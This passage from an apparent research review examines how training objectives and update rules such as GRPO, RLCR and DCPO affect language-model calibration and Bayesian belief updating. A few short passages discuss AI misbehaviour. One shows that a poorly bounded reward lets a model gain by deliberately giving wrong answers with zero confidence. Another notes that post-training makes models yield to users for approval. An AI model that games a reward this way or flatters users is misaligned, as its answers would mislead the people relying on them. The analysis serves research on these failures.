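Yaldiz and colleagues then kept the usual reward for the reasoning but trained the final token with log loss. The target was 100% for the model's answer if it was correct and an even split between the options if it was wrong. This lowered the largest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.148 to 0.106 and its accuracy by 1.4 points. But if a yes-or-no answer is right 70% of the time, its average target is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$, so a model that fitted the targets perfectly would still be overconfident.

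### The same reward with different update rules

The experiments so far compared reward with log loss. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) kept the reward fixed and changed the algorithm that learns from it. They wanted models that could predict the partly random results of scientific experiments. The model states the probability that an outcome will occur, and its reward is the log of the probability it gave to what happened. Since this is a proper scoring rule, an algorithm that maximises the average reward should produce calibrated forecasts.

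In all the algorithms, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and each gets a score called its advantage, which is roughly how much better it did than expected. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithms differ in how they calculate the advantage.

| Algorithm | Advantage of a response |
|---|---|
| PPO (proximal policy optimisation) | Its reward minus a second network's prediction of the reward |
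| RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) | Its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the prompt |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) | Its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation |

Bereket and Leskovec first trained a very simple model on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. The model had to learn each category's own fixed probability of a "yes". They then trained Qwen3-4B on real results from gene-silencing experiments. Given a gene and a group of marker genes that describe a cell's state, the model had to estimate the probability that silencing the gene would strongly affect that state. They tested it on genes that it had not seen silenced in training.

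| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

On the artificial data, the model trained with GRPO forecast 99% for categories where "yes" was more likely than not and 1% for the rest. Removing the division by the standard deviation eliminated this overconfidence. Accuracy was almost the same throughout, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

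To see what the division does, suppose an event has a 70% chance of occurring and the model produces two forecasts, 70% and 90%. The reward for each forecast is the log of the probability it assigns to the actual outcome.

| | Event occurs (70% of the time) | Event doesn't occur (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
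| Advantage of 90%, average subtracted | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Advantage of 90%, then divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the 90% forecast has a small positive advantage when the event occurs and a large negative one when it doesn't. Its average advantage is negative, so training correctly makes it less likely. The division rescales each group to the same spread, so the large negative advantages count no more than the small positive ones. The positive ones occur seven times out of ten, so training makes the 90% forecast more likely.

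The general case works the same way. Let $p$ be the true probability and $\hat p$ a forecast. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event occurs, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the same when it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec show that for large groups, the average advantage under GRPO is approximately

$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\bigl(\ln \hat p - \mu_1\bigr) + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\bigl(\ln(1-\hat p) - \mu_0\bigr).$$

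Without the two standard deviations, this expression is highest at $\hat p = p$. Now suppose that the model's forecasts lie close together around some value $m$. A small change in a forecast then changes $\ln \hat p$ in proportion to $1/m$ and $\ln(1-\hat p)$ in proportion to $1/(1-m)$, so $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are in the same proportion. Putting these into the expression gives the forecast that GRPO favours most:

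$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

If the model forecasts 50%, the second factor is 1 and GRPO favours the true probability. But if the model already forecasts the correct 70%, GRPO favours 84%. Once the model forecasts 84%, GRPO favours 93%, and so on up to the highest forecast available. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the model's current forecast treated as new evidence.

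The reward was the same for every algorithm, so knowing the reward is not enough to predict calibration. This corrects, more than refutes, the view that calibration comes from the loss function. GRPO with the division doesn't reliably maximise the average reward, and in the gene experiments the model's reward on held-out questions began to fall early in training. Calibration depends on the quantity that the updates actually increase, which can differ from the one the developers wrote down.

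The results for PPO and RLOO also show that methods which make rewarded actions more likely can produce well-calibrated forecasts when the reward is a proper score. But the fault in GRPO doesn't explain overconfidence in ordinary RLVR. When a mathematics problem has one right answer and the reward is 1 or 0, GRPO's division multiplies all the advantages for that problem by the same number, so it doesn't make large errors count for less than small ones. Ordinary RLVR produces overconfident outputs because its expected reward keeps rising as the model gives its best answer more often.

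### Paying for calibration

If a plain reward for correct answers leaves confidence out, developers can add it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

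$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

which is the usual reward for correctness minus a Brier penalty. Suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The honest report earns most. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

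$$p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model reports $q = p$. The first term rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The second property is easy to lose. If the reward consisted only of the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and giving it a confidence of zero. Adding the reward for correctness prevents this, but only if the penalty is bounded. With log loss in place of the Brier penalty, an honest model earns on average

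$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The expected reward is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65, while a nonsense answer given with zero confidence earns 0. A model that was 60% sure of its best answer would therefore earn more by deliberately giving a wrong one with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule works if the reward for correctness is large enough.

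They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions unlike its training data, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The confidences in the table are those the model stated, except in the third row, where they come from a second network trained on correct and incorrect answers.

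| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | New tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. It also improved AUROC, which lowering every confidence by the same amount would not have done. The gains carried over to new tasks, where plain RLVR had made calibration slightly worse than in the base model. But the ECE on those tasks was still large, at 0.21, and the model often gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%.

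RLCR changed both the reward and the instructions, which now told the model to analyze uncertainty. Damani and colleagues therefore tested the two changes separately, and the reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. Giving the RLVR model the same instructions lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09.

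The RLVR model still had some information about which answers were right. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence did no better than chance. This gap fits the view that post-training mainly changes what a model outputs. After training on mathematics, however, the token probabilities were almost useless too, with an AUROC of 0.52.

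### Confidence in several answers at once

A single answer with a single confidence omits the probabilities the model assigns to other answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is one point for each correct answer, minus the average of the three Brier penalties. In one example, a model assigned 40% to tuberculosis and 30% each to pneumonia and bronchitis for a feverish, underweight patient who was coughing up blood.

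Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B models in this way on medical diagnosis, HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and programming. The table shows the ECE of each model's first-choice answer.

| Training | Diagnosis | HotpotQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, rewarded for correctness | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, calibration reward | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, rewarded for correctness | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
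| Three answers, calibration reward | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The calibration reward helped in every case, but by very different amounts. On HotpotQA, the model that listed three answers was much worse calibrated than the one that gave a single answer. Its three confidences tended strongly to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three for less than 30% of the questions. Lower confidences would have increased its reward, but it rarely produced them. In diagnosis, listing several answers also reduced the accuracy of the first choice from 55% to 43%.

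A reward can only reinforce confidence levels that the model sometimes states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this as a general obstacle, because models that start with a narrow range of stated confidence explore too little during training. It proposes first fine-tuning the model on confidence targets calculated from the model's own sampled answers, so that it starts reinforcement learning with a wider range. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks and several kinds of calibration reward.

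### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, ICML, 2026) argues that combined rewards such as RLCR face a more basic problem. It reports that the training step that would most improve accuracy conflicts with the one that would most improve calibration.

Let $R$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to it. Correct responses usually carry somewhat higher confidence than wrong ones, so $\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$ is positive. A step that makes correct responses more likely therefore also raises the model's average confidence $\bar\phi$. If the model is already overconfident, higher confidence increases its calibration loss $\ell$. Ma and colleagues measure the agreement between the two steps with an inner product, which is negative when the steps oppose each other:

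$$\bigl\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \bigr\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar\phi}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi) < 0.$$

This calculation holds accuracy fixed inside the calibration loss, so it leaves out how a change in accuracy affects the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, with a stated confidence of 95%, and the other half are wrong, with a stated confidence of 85%. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%. If training raises the share of correct responses to 60%, average confidence rises to 91%, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 31. Replacing a wrong response with a correct one adds 1 to the count of correct answers and at most 1 to the total confidence, so it can't widen the gap in an overconfident model. If the loss is the squared gap and the calculation includes the change in accuracy, the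 conflict disappears.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO). The model first reasons and answers, then states its confidence. DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. The confidence target combines whether this answer was correct with how many of the model's eight attempts at the problem were correct. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, using stated confidence throughout.

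| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, rewarded for correctness | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Separating the two rewards raised accuracy by 3.5 points and halved the calibration error. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO scored 40.0%. Ma and colleagues present this gap as the accuracy lost by combining the rewards, but over all five benchmarks the gap was only 0.9 points. Asking for a stated confidence seems to have reduced accuracy more, because the GRPO model scored 60.4% when it wasn't asked for one.

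Noise may explain the benefit of separation better than a conflict does. A single attempt succeeds or fails partly by luck, and Ma and colleagues found that the size of the training updates fluctuated much more when confidence was compared with only that result. The average over eight attempts is a steadier target. It also makes up for a weakness in their reward, which uses the absolute error between confidence and target. Absolute error rewards false certainty when the target is 1 or 0, but much less when the target is a frequency such as 5 out of 8.

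Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. They found that GRPO can leave a model assigning higher probability to its wrong responses than to its right ones. They changed the advantage to account for the model's uncertainty, which improved the ranking of right responses over wrong ones by up to 15% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and kept accuracy at least comparable to GRPO's. The evidence so far is that training for calibration need not reduce accuracy much if developers design the reward and the updates carefully.

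### A cleaner experiment

These studies come much closer to isolating the objective than the GPT-4 plots do, but each leaves some other factor uncontrolled. A cleaner experiment would train copies of the same base model on different rewards, starting from a model that had only been trained to predict text. Starting from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning would show only whether the damage is reversible. Either all the copies would reason before answering or none would. The experimenters would use the same update rule for every reward and check that each copy began with the same range of stated confidences.

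The training data are harder to hold fixed. Imitation uses answers written beforehand, while reinforcement learning uses answers the model writes as it learns. *Know When You're Wrong* narrowed this difference by having the model imitate its own correct solutions. Imitating the solutions supplied with a set of grade-school math problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while imitating the model's own solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%. With the supplied solutions, a change in calibration could have come from the loss of ability rather than from the objective.

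The experimenters would also have to measure confidence at several stages, because which training method does best can depend on when confidence is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared imitation, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on the model's own responses. Distillation gave the most useful confidence before the model began to reason, imitation gave the best signal for when to stop reasoning, and reinforcement learning gave the most reliable confidence in finished responses.

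Random outcomes with known probabilities, like those in the artificial data of Bereket and Leskovec, would suit such an experiment. Experimenters could train one copy of the base model to predict the outcomes with log loss, reward a second with the log score of its stated forecasts, and give a third one point for each correct yes-or-no guess. If calibration comes from the loss function, the first two should learn to say 70% when the chance is 70%, while the third should guess "yes" every time. They could then offer the third model a guaranteed fraction of a point in place of its guess, and vary the fraction. If it switched from guessing to taking the offer at 0.7 points, it would have kept an accurate probability that its training never required it to state. All the controlled experiments described here used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the test would also need to be repeated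 on much larger ones.

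## Whether language models revise their beliefs correctly on new evidence

A model can be well calibrated without learning from evidence. Suppose every coin in a large set lands on one side 75% of the time, and half the coins favor heads. Someone who always gives a 50% chance that a coin favors heads, even after it lands heads ten times in a row, is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. To test learning separately, researchers show a model some evidence and compare the change in its probability with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

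### One toss of a biased coin

A coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads (landing heads 75% of the time) or towards tails (landing heads 25% of the time). If it lands heads, the odds that it is biased towards heads should rise from 1:1 to 3:1, because heads is three times as likely from that coin. The probability therefore rises from 50% to 75%, and the log odds rise by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. A second heads should raise the log odds by the same amount, which makes them a convenient scale for measuring updates.

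| Observer | Change in log odds, as a share of the correct change | Belief after one heads | Belief after two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 63% | 75% |
| Correct | 1 | 75% | 90% |
| Hasty | 2 | 90% | 99% |

The cautious observer needs two tosses to learn what one should have taught. The hasty observer counts every toss twice.

### Predictable changes of mind

Outside such simple games, nobody knows the correct update. There is still a test, based on a property that mathematicians call the martingale property. If $b_t$ is a rational agent's belief now and $b_{t+1}$ its belief after the next piece of evidence, then

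$$\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1} \mid b_t] = b_t.$$

If an agent expects new evidence to raise its confidence on average, its confidence should already be higher. After one heads, the correct observer is at 75%. A second heads, which has a 62.5% chance, would raise its belief to 90%, and tails would return it to 50%. The average is $0.625 \times 90\% + 0.375 \times 50\% = 75\%$, so the observer expects no change. The cautious observer will move from 63% to 66% on average, and the hasty one will fall from 90% to 80%. Because these changes are partly predictable, someone could detect the error without knowing how the coin works.

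The test can't certify that an agent updates correctly, since the person who always says 50% passes it.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied an early version of the test to in-context learning, where a model infers a pattern from examples in its prompt. They imagine a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported their results. A model could predict the next patient's result at once, or it could first invent results for other patients and then predict. The inventions contain no new information about the drug. Averaged over many runs, they should therefore leave the prediction unchanged:

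$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n}).$$

Here $z_{1:n}$ are the observed results and $Z_{n+k}$ is any later one. Falck and colleagues ran three artificial experiments on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short runs of invented data, but the predictions drifted over longer runs. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. The results rule out exact Bayesian inference in these older models, though a model that fails the test could still usefully approximate it over short runs.

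He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the test on reasoning. They had six models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read each step of the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported a given answer, from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score $M$ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the changes:

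$$\Delta b = M\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon.$$

If $M$ is 0.1, a belief that starts ten points higher gains one point more at each step. A positive score means that beliefs grow stronger in the direction they already lean. When models reasoned in a chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically reduced the average only slightly.

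A positive score doesn't always mean faulty reasoning. The cautious observer would also get one, because their belief starts too close to 50% and keeps moving in the right direction. Accuracy helps separate the two cases. In the forecasting domain, setups with scores near zero did slightly better than guessing 50% every time, and setups with scores around 0.04 did worse. This suggests that the models were mostly growing more confident in their initial views without good reason, although a correlation between setups can't prove it. He and colleagues found no such relation for paper reviews.

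Two of the six models, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1, were trained from the same base model, but R1 had much more reinforcement learning for reasoning. R1's score was lower in eight of nine matched chain-of-thought setups. This is only weak evidence that training on reward need not harden beliefs, because the score measures change per step, and a model that reasons for longer may spread the same hardening over more steps. He and colleagues left a systematic study of such training to later work.

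### First answers and criticism

A model's own earlier answer is not new evidence, so seeing it again shouldn't make the model more confident. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. A language model, unlike a person, can answer a question a second time with no memory of its first answer, so they could measure how that memory affects the second answer. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview all became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and were markedly reluctant to change it.

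The same models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed. Under Bayes' rule, equally reliable advisers should shift a model's log odds by the same amount whether they agree or disagree with it. Suppose a model is 70% sure of one of two options, and an adviser is right 75% of the time. Agreement should multiply the model's odds by three, raising its confidence to 87.5%, while disagreement should divide them by three, lowering it to about 44%.

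These biases help explain how one model can seem both stubborn and easily talked out of a correct answer. Post-training may make models easier to talk out of correct answers, separately from teaching them to yield to users for approval. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared components that pick up a stated opinion in two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The ten strongest had more than twice as much effect in the instruction-tuned model as in the base model, though selecting the strongest components in one model tends to exaggerate such a gap.

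### Learning a traveller's preferences

*Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn to update correctly when trained to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a fixed weight for each feature, from −1 to 1, which the assistant must infer. It starts with a probability for every combination of weights and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each choice.

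In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined three of these models, all 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. One had no training on the task, one had learned to predict the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, and one had learned to predict the user's actual choices. The two trained models differed only in the answers they learned from.

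| Trained to predict | Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | Agreement when its decoded beliefs go through the assistant's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | Near chance (33%) | Not reported |
| The user's actual choices | 69% | 78% |
| The assistant's recommendations | 84% | 86% |

The starting model learned almost nothing useful from the user's choices. Training on the user's actual choices helped a good deal, and training on the assistant's recommendations helped more, even though the assistant was sometimes wrong about what the user wanted.

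That is hard to explain on the simple view that calibration comes from the loss function, because both models were trained with the same kind of loss. Log loss on actual choices is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited examples a model should learn the right probabilities. But individual choices are noisy training data, because in the first round nobody could know what the user wants, yet the training treats one flight as the right answer. The assistant's recommendation reflects what the evidence supported at that point, and a network can probably learn that from fewer examples.

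To find the source of the difference, Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to decode each model's beliefs about the user, then applied the assistant's formula for choosing a flight to those beliefs. This nearly halved the gap between the two trained models, from 15 points to 8, so the model trained on actual choices had learned more about the user than its recommendations showed. Its beliefs were also worse than the other model's. When the researchers inserted the better model's beliefs into this model, its recommendations changed in the right way more often, but still less often than the better model's did.

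Both trained models gave about the same recommendations when the researchers shuffled the order of the earlier rounds, as a Bayesian would. However, both put too much probability on their top-ranked flight, compared with the assistant. The uncertainty of the model trained on the assistant's recommendations correlated more strongly with the assistant's own uncertainty (0.61, against 0.30 for the other model).

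Qiu and colleagues reported that the skill carried over to other recommendation tasks. This is encouraging, but those tasks have much the same structure as the flight task. Tsvilodub and colleagues want tests on other kinds of problem before anyone concludes that the pattern extends beyond inferring preferences.

### Rewarding the belief or the decision

The flight experiments varied the answers that a model imitates, while *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied what the model is rewarded for. The model sees a table of past cases with yes-or-no features and outcomes, then a new case. The frequencies in the table give the correct probability for the new case. The model must report that probability and, separately, make a decision under stated costs.

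Current models can revise their beliefs correctly when the problem is easy. With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made perfect decisions if they reasoned first, and the beliefs they reported would have led to the same decisions. With five features, losses appeared, mostly because the models' beliefs were inaccurate. Some of these losses may reflect a disagreement about how to read the table, because they shrank when Sun and colleagues based the reference probability on which features were present instead of how many. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often chose badly even when its stated probability was good.

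Sun and colleagues then trained models with reinforcement learning. One reward scored the stated probability $\hat p$ against the correct one $p^*$,

$$r = 1 - (\hat p - p^*)^2,$$

and another scored only the decision. Rewarding beliefs improved beliefs but didn't reliably improve decisions. Rewarding decisions improved decisions without a matching improvement in beliefs. Training on both improved both, as long as the test asked its questions in the same format as the training.

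This is evidence against the idea that requiring good decisions is enough to produce accurate *stated* probabilities. It is weaker evidence against the claim that demanding goals force accurate beliefs of some kind. A model that decides well across many different costs acts as if it had a good probability, like the agent that chose between a bet and a varying sure payment. The probability it acts on may have improved while the one it reports did not. Sun and colleagues suspect instead that the models learned a shortcut from evidence to action, and stated beliefs alone can't settle which explanation is right.

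### The same model before and after post-training

Comparisons between a base model and its own post-trained version give the most direct evidence of the training objective's effect. Few such comparisons measure belief updating, and the most relevant ones date from the second half of 2026.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts in the study as either 20% or 80%. If a model takes this share as its prior, changing it from 20% to 80% should raise the log odds of "AI" by $\ln 16 = 2.77$ for every text.

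| Models | Change in log odds | The same change as probabilities, if centred on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 20% to 80% |
| Base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | From 48%–52% up to 33%–67% |
| Five of six post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | From 14%–86% up to 0.4%–99.6% |

The base models behaved like the cautious observer of the coin, and most of the post-trained models behaved like the hasty one. The exception was OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model, which moved by 1.17 before post-training and 1.21 after.

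Part of the change may reflect scale, because post-trained models gave more extreme log odds in general, including larger differences between texts. Doubling every log odds would turn a correct 75% into 90%, so a model that only scaled up its log odds would seem to over-update on everything. Relative to the spread of each model's answers, the stated share still had more influence after post-training in five of the six families, but the increase was much smaller. The prompt's wording also mattered, as naming the human share first reduced the shift in post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61.

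Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, separated the effects of the post-training objective from those of the data. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by simple rules, for which they could compute the correct posterior exactly, and then post-trained them under controlled conditions. Each model had to tell whether a few odd observations were noise, isolated exceptions or signs of a richer rule. Changing the post-training data shifted the model's implied prior, the probability it initially gave the richer rule, while changing the objective altered how sharp its predictions were. Where post-training had weakened the response to evidence of the richer rule, the information could still be decoded from the network, and most of the response could be recovered.

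This is the cleanest separation so far, and it suggests that the overshooting in Laubrock's models could come more from sharpened predictions than from a new way of weighing evidence. But the transformers were tiny, and Laubrock's models went through post-training that changed the data and the objective at the same time.

Sharpening leaves a model's first choice the same, so it doesn't explain everything. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) examines those first choices. A hidden program turns one string of bits into another. The model sees up to eight examples, one at a time, and after each it predicts the program's output for a new string. To compute a reference answer, Ozelim and Zenil listed 86 million short programs and gave the shorter ones a higher prior probability.

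The examples contain no noise, so under any prior, a Bayesian learner's probability for the true program can only rise as examples arrive. The learner may still abandon a correct answer for a while if a wrong program gains more probability. The reference learner abandoned one correct answer for every nine it gained, and always recovered, while the language models abandoned one for every two. In the two model families with base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions, the number of correct answers abandoned over 120 tasks rose from each version to the next.

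| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 9 | 39 | 54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 35 | 60 | 69 |

Ozelim and Zenil take this to mean that post-training makes it harder for a model to keep a hypothesis. Other results from their full set of models look like the hasty observer's mistake. In 69 of 81 runs, the model's probabilities were further from the reference after one example than after none. In the runs where they classified errors, 41% of the wrong answers copied an output from the prompt, most often the latest one.

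The distances from the reference are harder to interpret than the abandoned answers. The models were not told which programs were possible or that shorter ones were more likely, so a model with a different but reasonable prior would also be far from the reference. Two families are also too few to establish a general effect, and each stage of post-training changed both the data and the objective.

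Post-training may make models' beliefs about ordinary facts more stable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen on statements both versions believed about city locations, medical uses and word meanings. The tuned version had the more stable beliefs in 77.8% of the comparisons. This doesn't contradict the finding that tuned models drop half-formed hypotheses too readily, because stable beliefs about ordinary facts are usually desirable.

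### Forecasting one search at a time

Forecasting systems have to update on messier evidence than coins and bit strings. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches the web for up to ten steps before it answers a yes-or-no question. At every step, a language model rewrites a short record containing a probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. Agents that commit to an answer before they have enough evidence are a known problem, and this record at least makes the state of the evidence explicit.

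One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model's estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after it read that attempts to rename places usually fail. The estimate rose to 65% when the model found that the US president had signed an order and Google Maps had changed its label. Eight steps later, the model submitted 28%, and the correct answer was no. It made this last change without a new search result, by combining two facts it already had. The page's web address looked like that of an old static page, and the site used fixed map images that somebody would have to edit by hand. An ideal Bayesian would have lowered its estimate as soon as it had both facts, but real reasoners sometimes need longer, so a belief that changes without new evidence isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning.

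On 400 questions, the system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, which is $100(1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{BS}})$, where BS is the Brier score. Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 50. A baseline built from market prices and past frequencies scored 69.9. In a separate comparison, keeping the written record improved the score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4.

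Murphy also tried doing the arithmetic properly. In this version the language model only judges the evidence, and Bayes' rule does the updating. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rates from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the answer were yes, $r_t(1)$, and if it were no, $r_t(0)$. The final belief $b_T$ is then

$$\mathrm{logit}\, b_T = \mathrm{logit}\, b_0 + \alpha \sum_{t} \ln\frac{r_t(1) + 0.5}{r_t(0) + 0.5}.$$

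The factor $\alpha$ discounts the evidence because several web pages often repeat the same story and shouldn't count as independent. With ratings of 8 and 4 and an $\alpha$ of 0.35, a search result moves a belief from 50% to about 56%.

| Method, on the same 80 questions | Brier Index | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability, never updated | 63.1 | 0.117 |
| Bayes' rule with rated evidence, best version | 65.7 | 0.103 |
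| Language model rewrites its own probability | 70.4 | 0.083 |

Explicit updating was less accurate even though Murphy chose $\alpha$ to suit these same questions. When Flash rated the full search results instead of short summaries, the best $\alpha$ was sometimes zero, meaning the system was most accurate when it ignored the evidence.

Bayes' rule gives the right answer when the likelihoods are right, but the ratings are a crude substitute for likelihoods, and their errors carry over into the forecast. The language model seems better at judging what a body of evidence implies than how typical each piece would be under two hypotheses. Asking it for the likelihood ratio directly worked even worse, because the ratios were too large and often favored the wrong hypothesis.

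## When a training objective rewards false or inflated beliefs

An objective that ignores calibration leaves a network's errors uncorrected. A worse objective would reward the errors, and training would then push the network's beliefs away from the evidence. Philosophers and biologists have long debated whether natural selection does the same to animals' beliefs, since it also rewards results rather than accuracy.

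### Useful false beliefs in evolution

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett asked whether evolution ever favoured false beliefs for their own sake. They set strict conditions, the first being that the falsehood must have been useful regularly, not just by luck. It must also be useful in itself, rather than a by-product of something else. A car mirror that makes other cars look farther away fails this condition, because the distortion is only a side effect of widening the view. Finally, the supposed belief must be more than a cautious way of acting. Someone who looks for snakes before stepping over every log need not believe that a snake is there.

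The only candidate they accepted as adaptive misbelief was positive illusions, unrealistically favourable views of one's own abilities and prospects, which might help directly by keeping up effort or health. In response, Wilson and Lynn (2010) thought that adaptive misbelief is common but that positive illusions are a weak example of it, while *It is likely misbelief never has a function* (2010) questioned whether even positive illusions qualify.

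The condition about cautious action matters most for AI, because it challenges the best-known argument for useful error. According to error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, when one kind of mistake can be much more harmful than another, selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful one. A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) recalls an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal survives because it sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away. But an animal that saw the distance correctly and fled at 30 feet would survive just as well.

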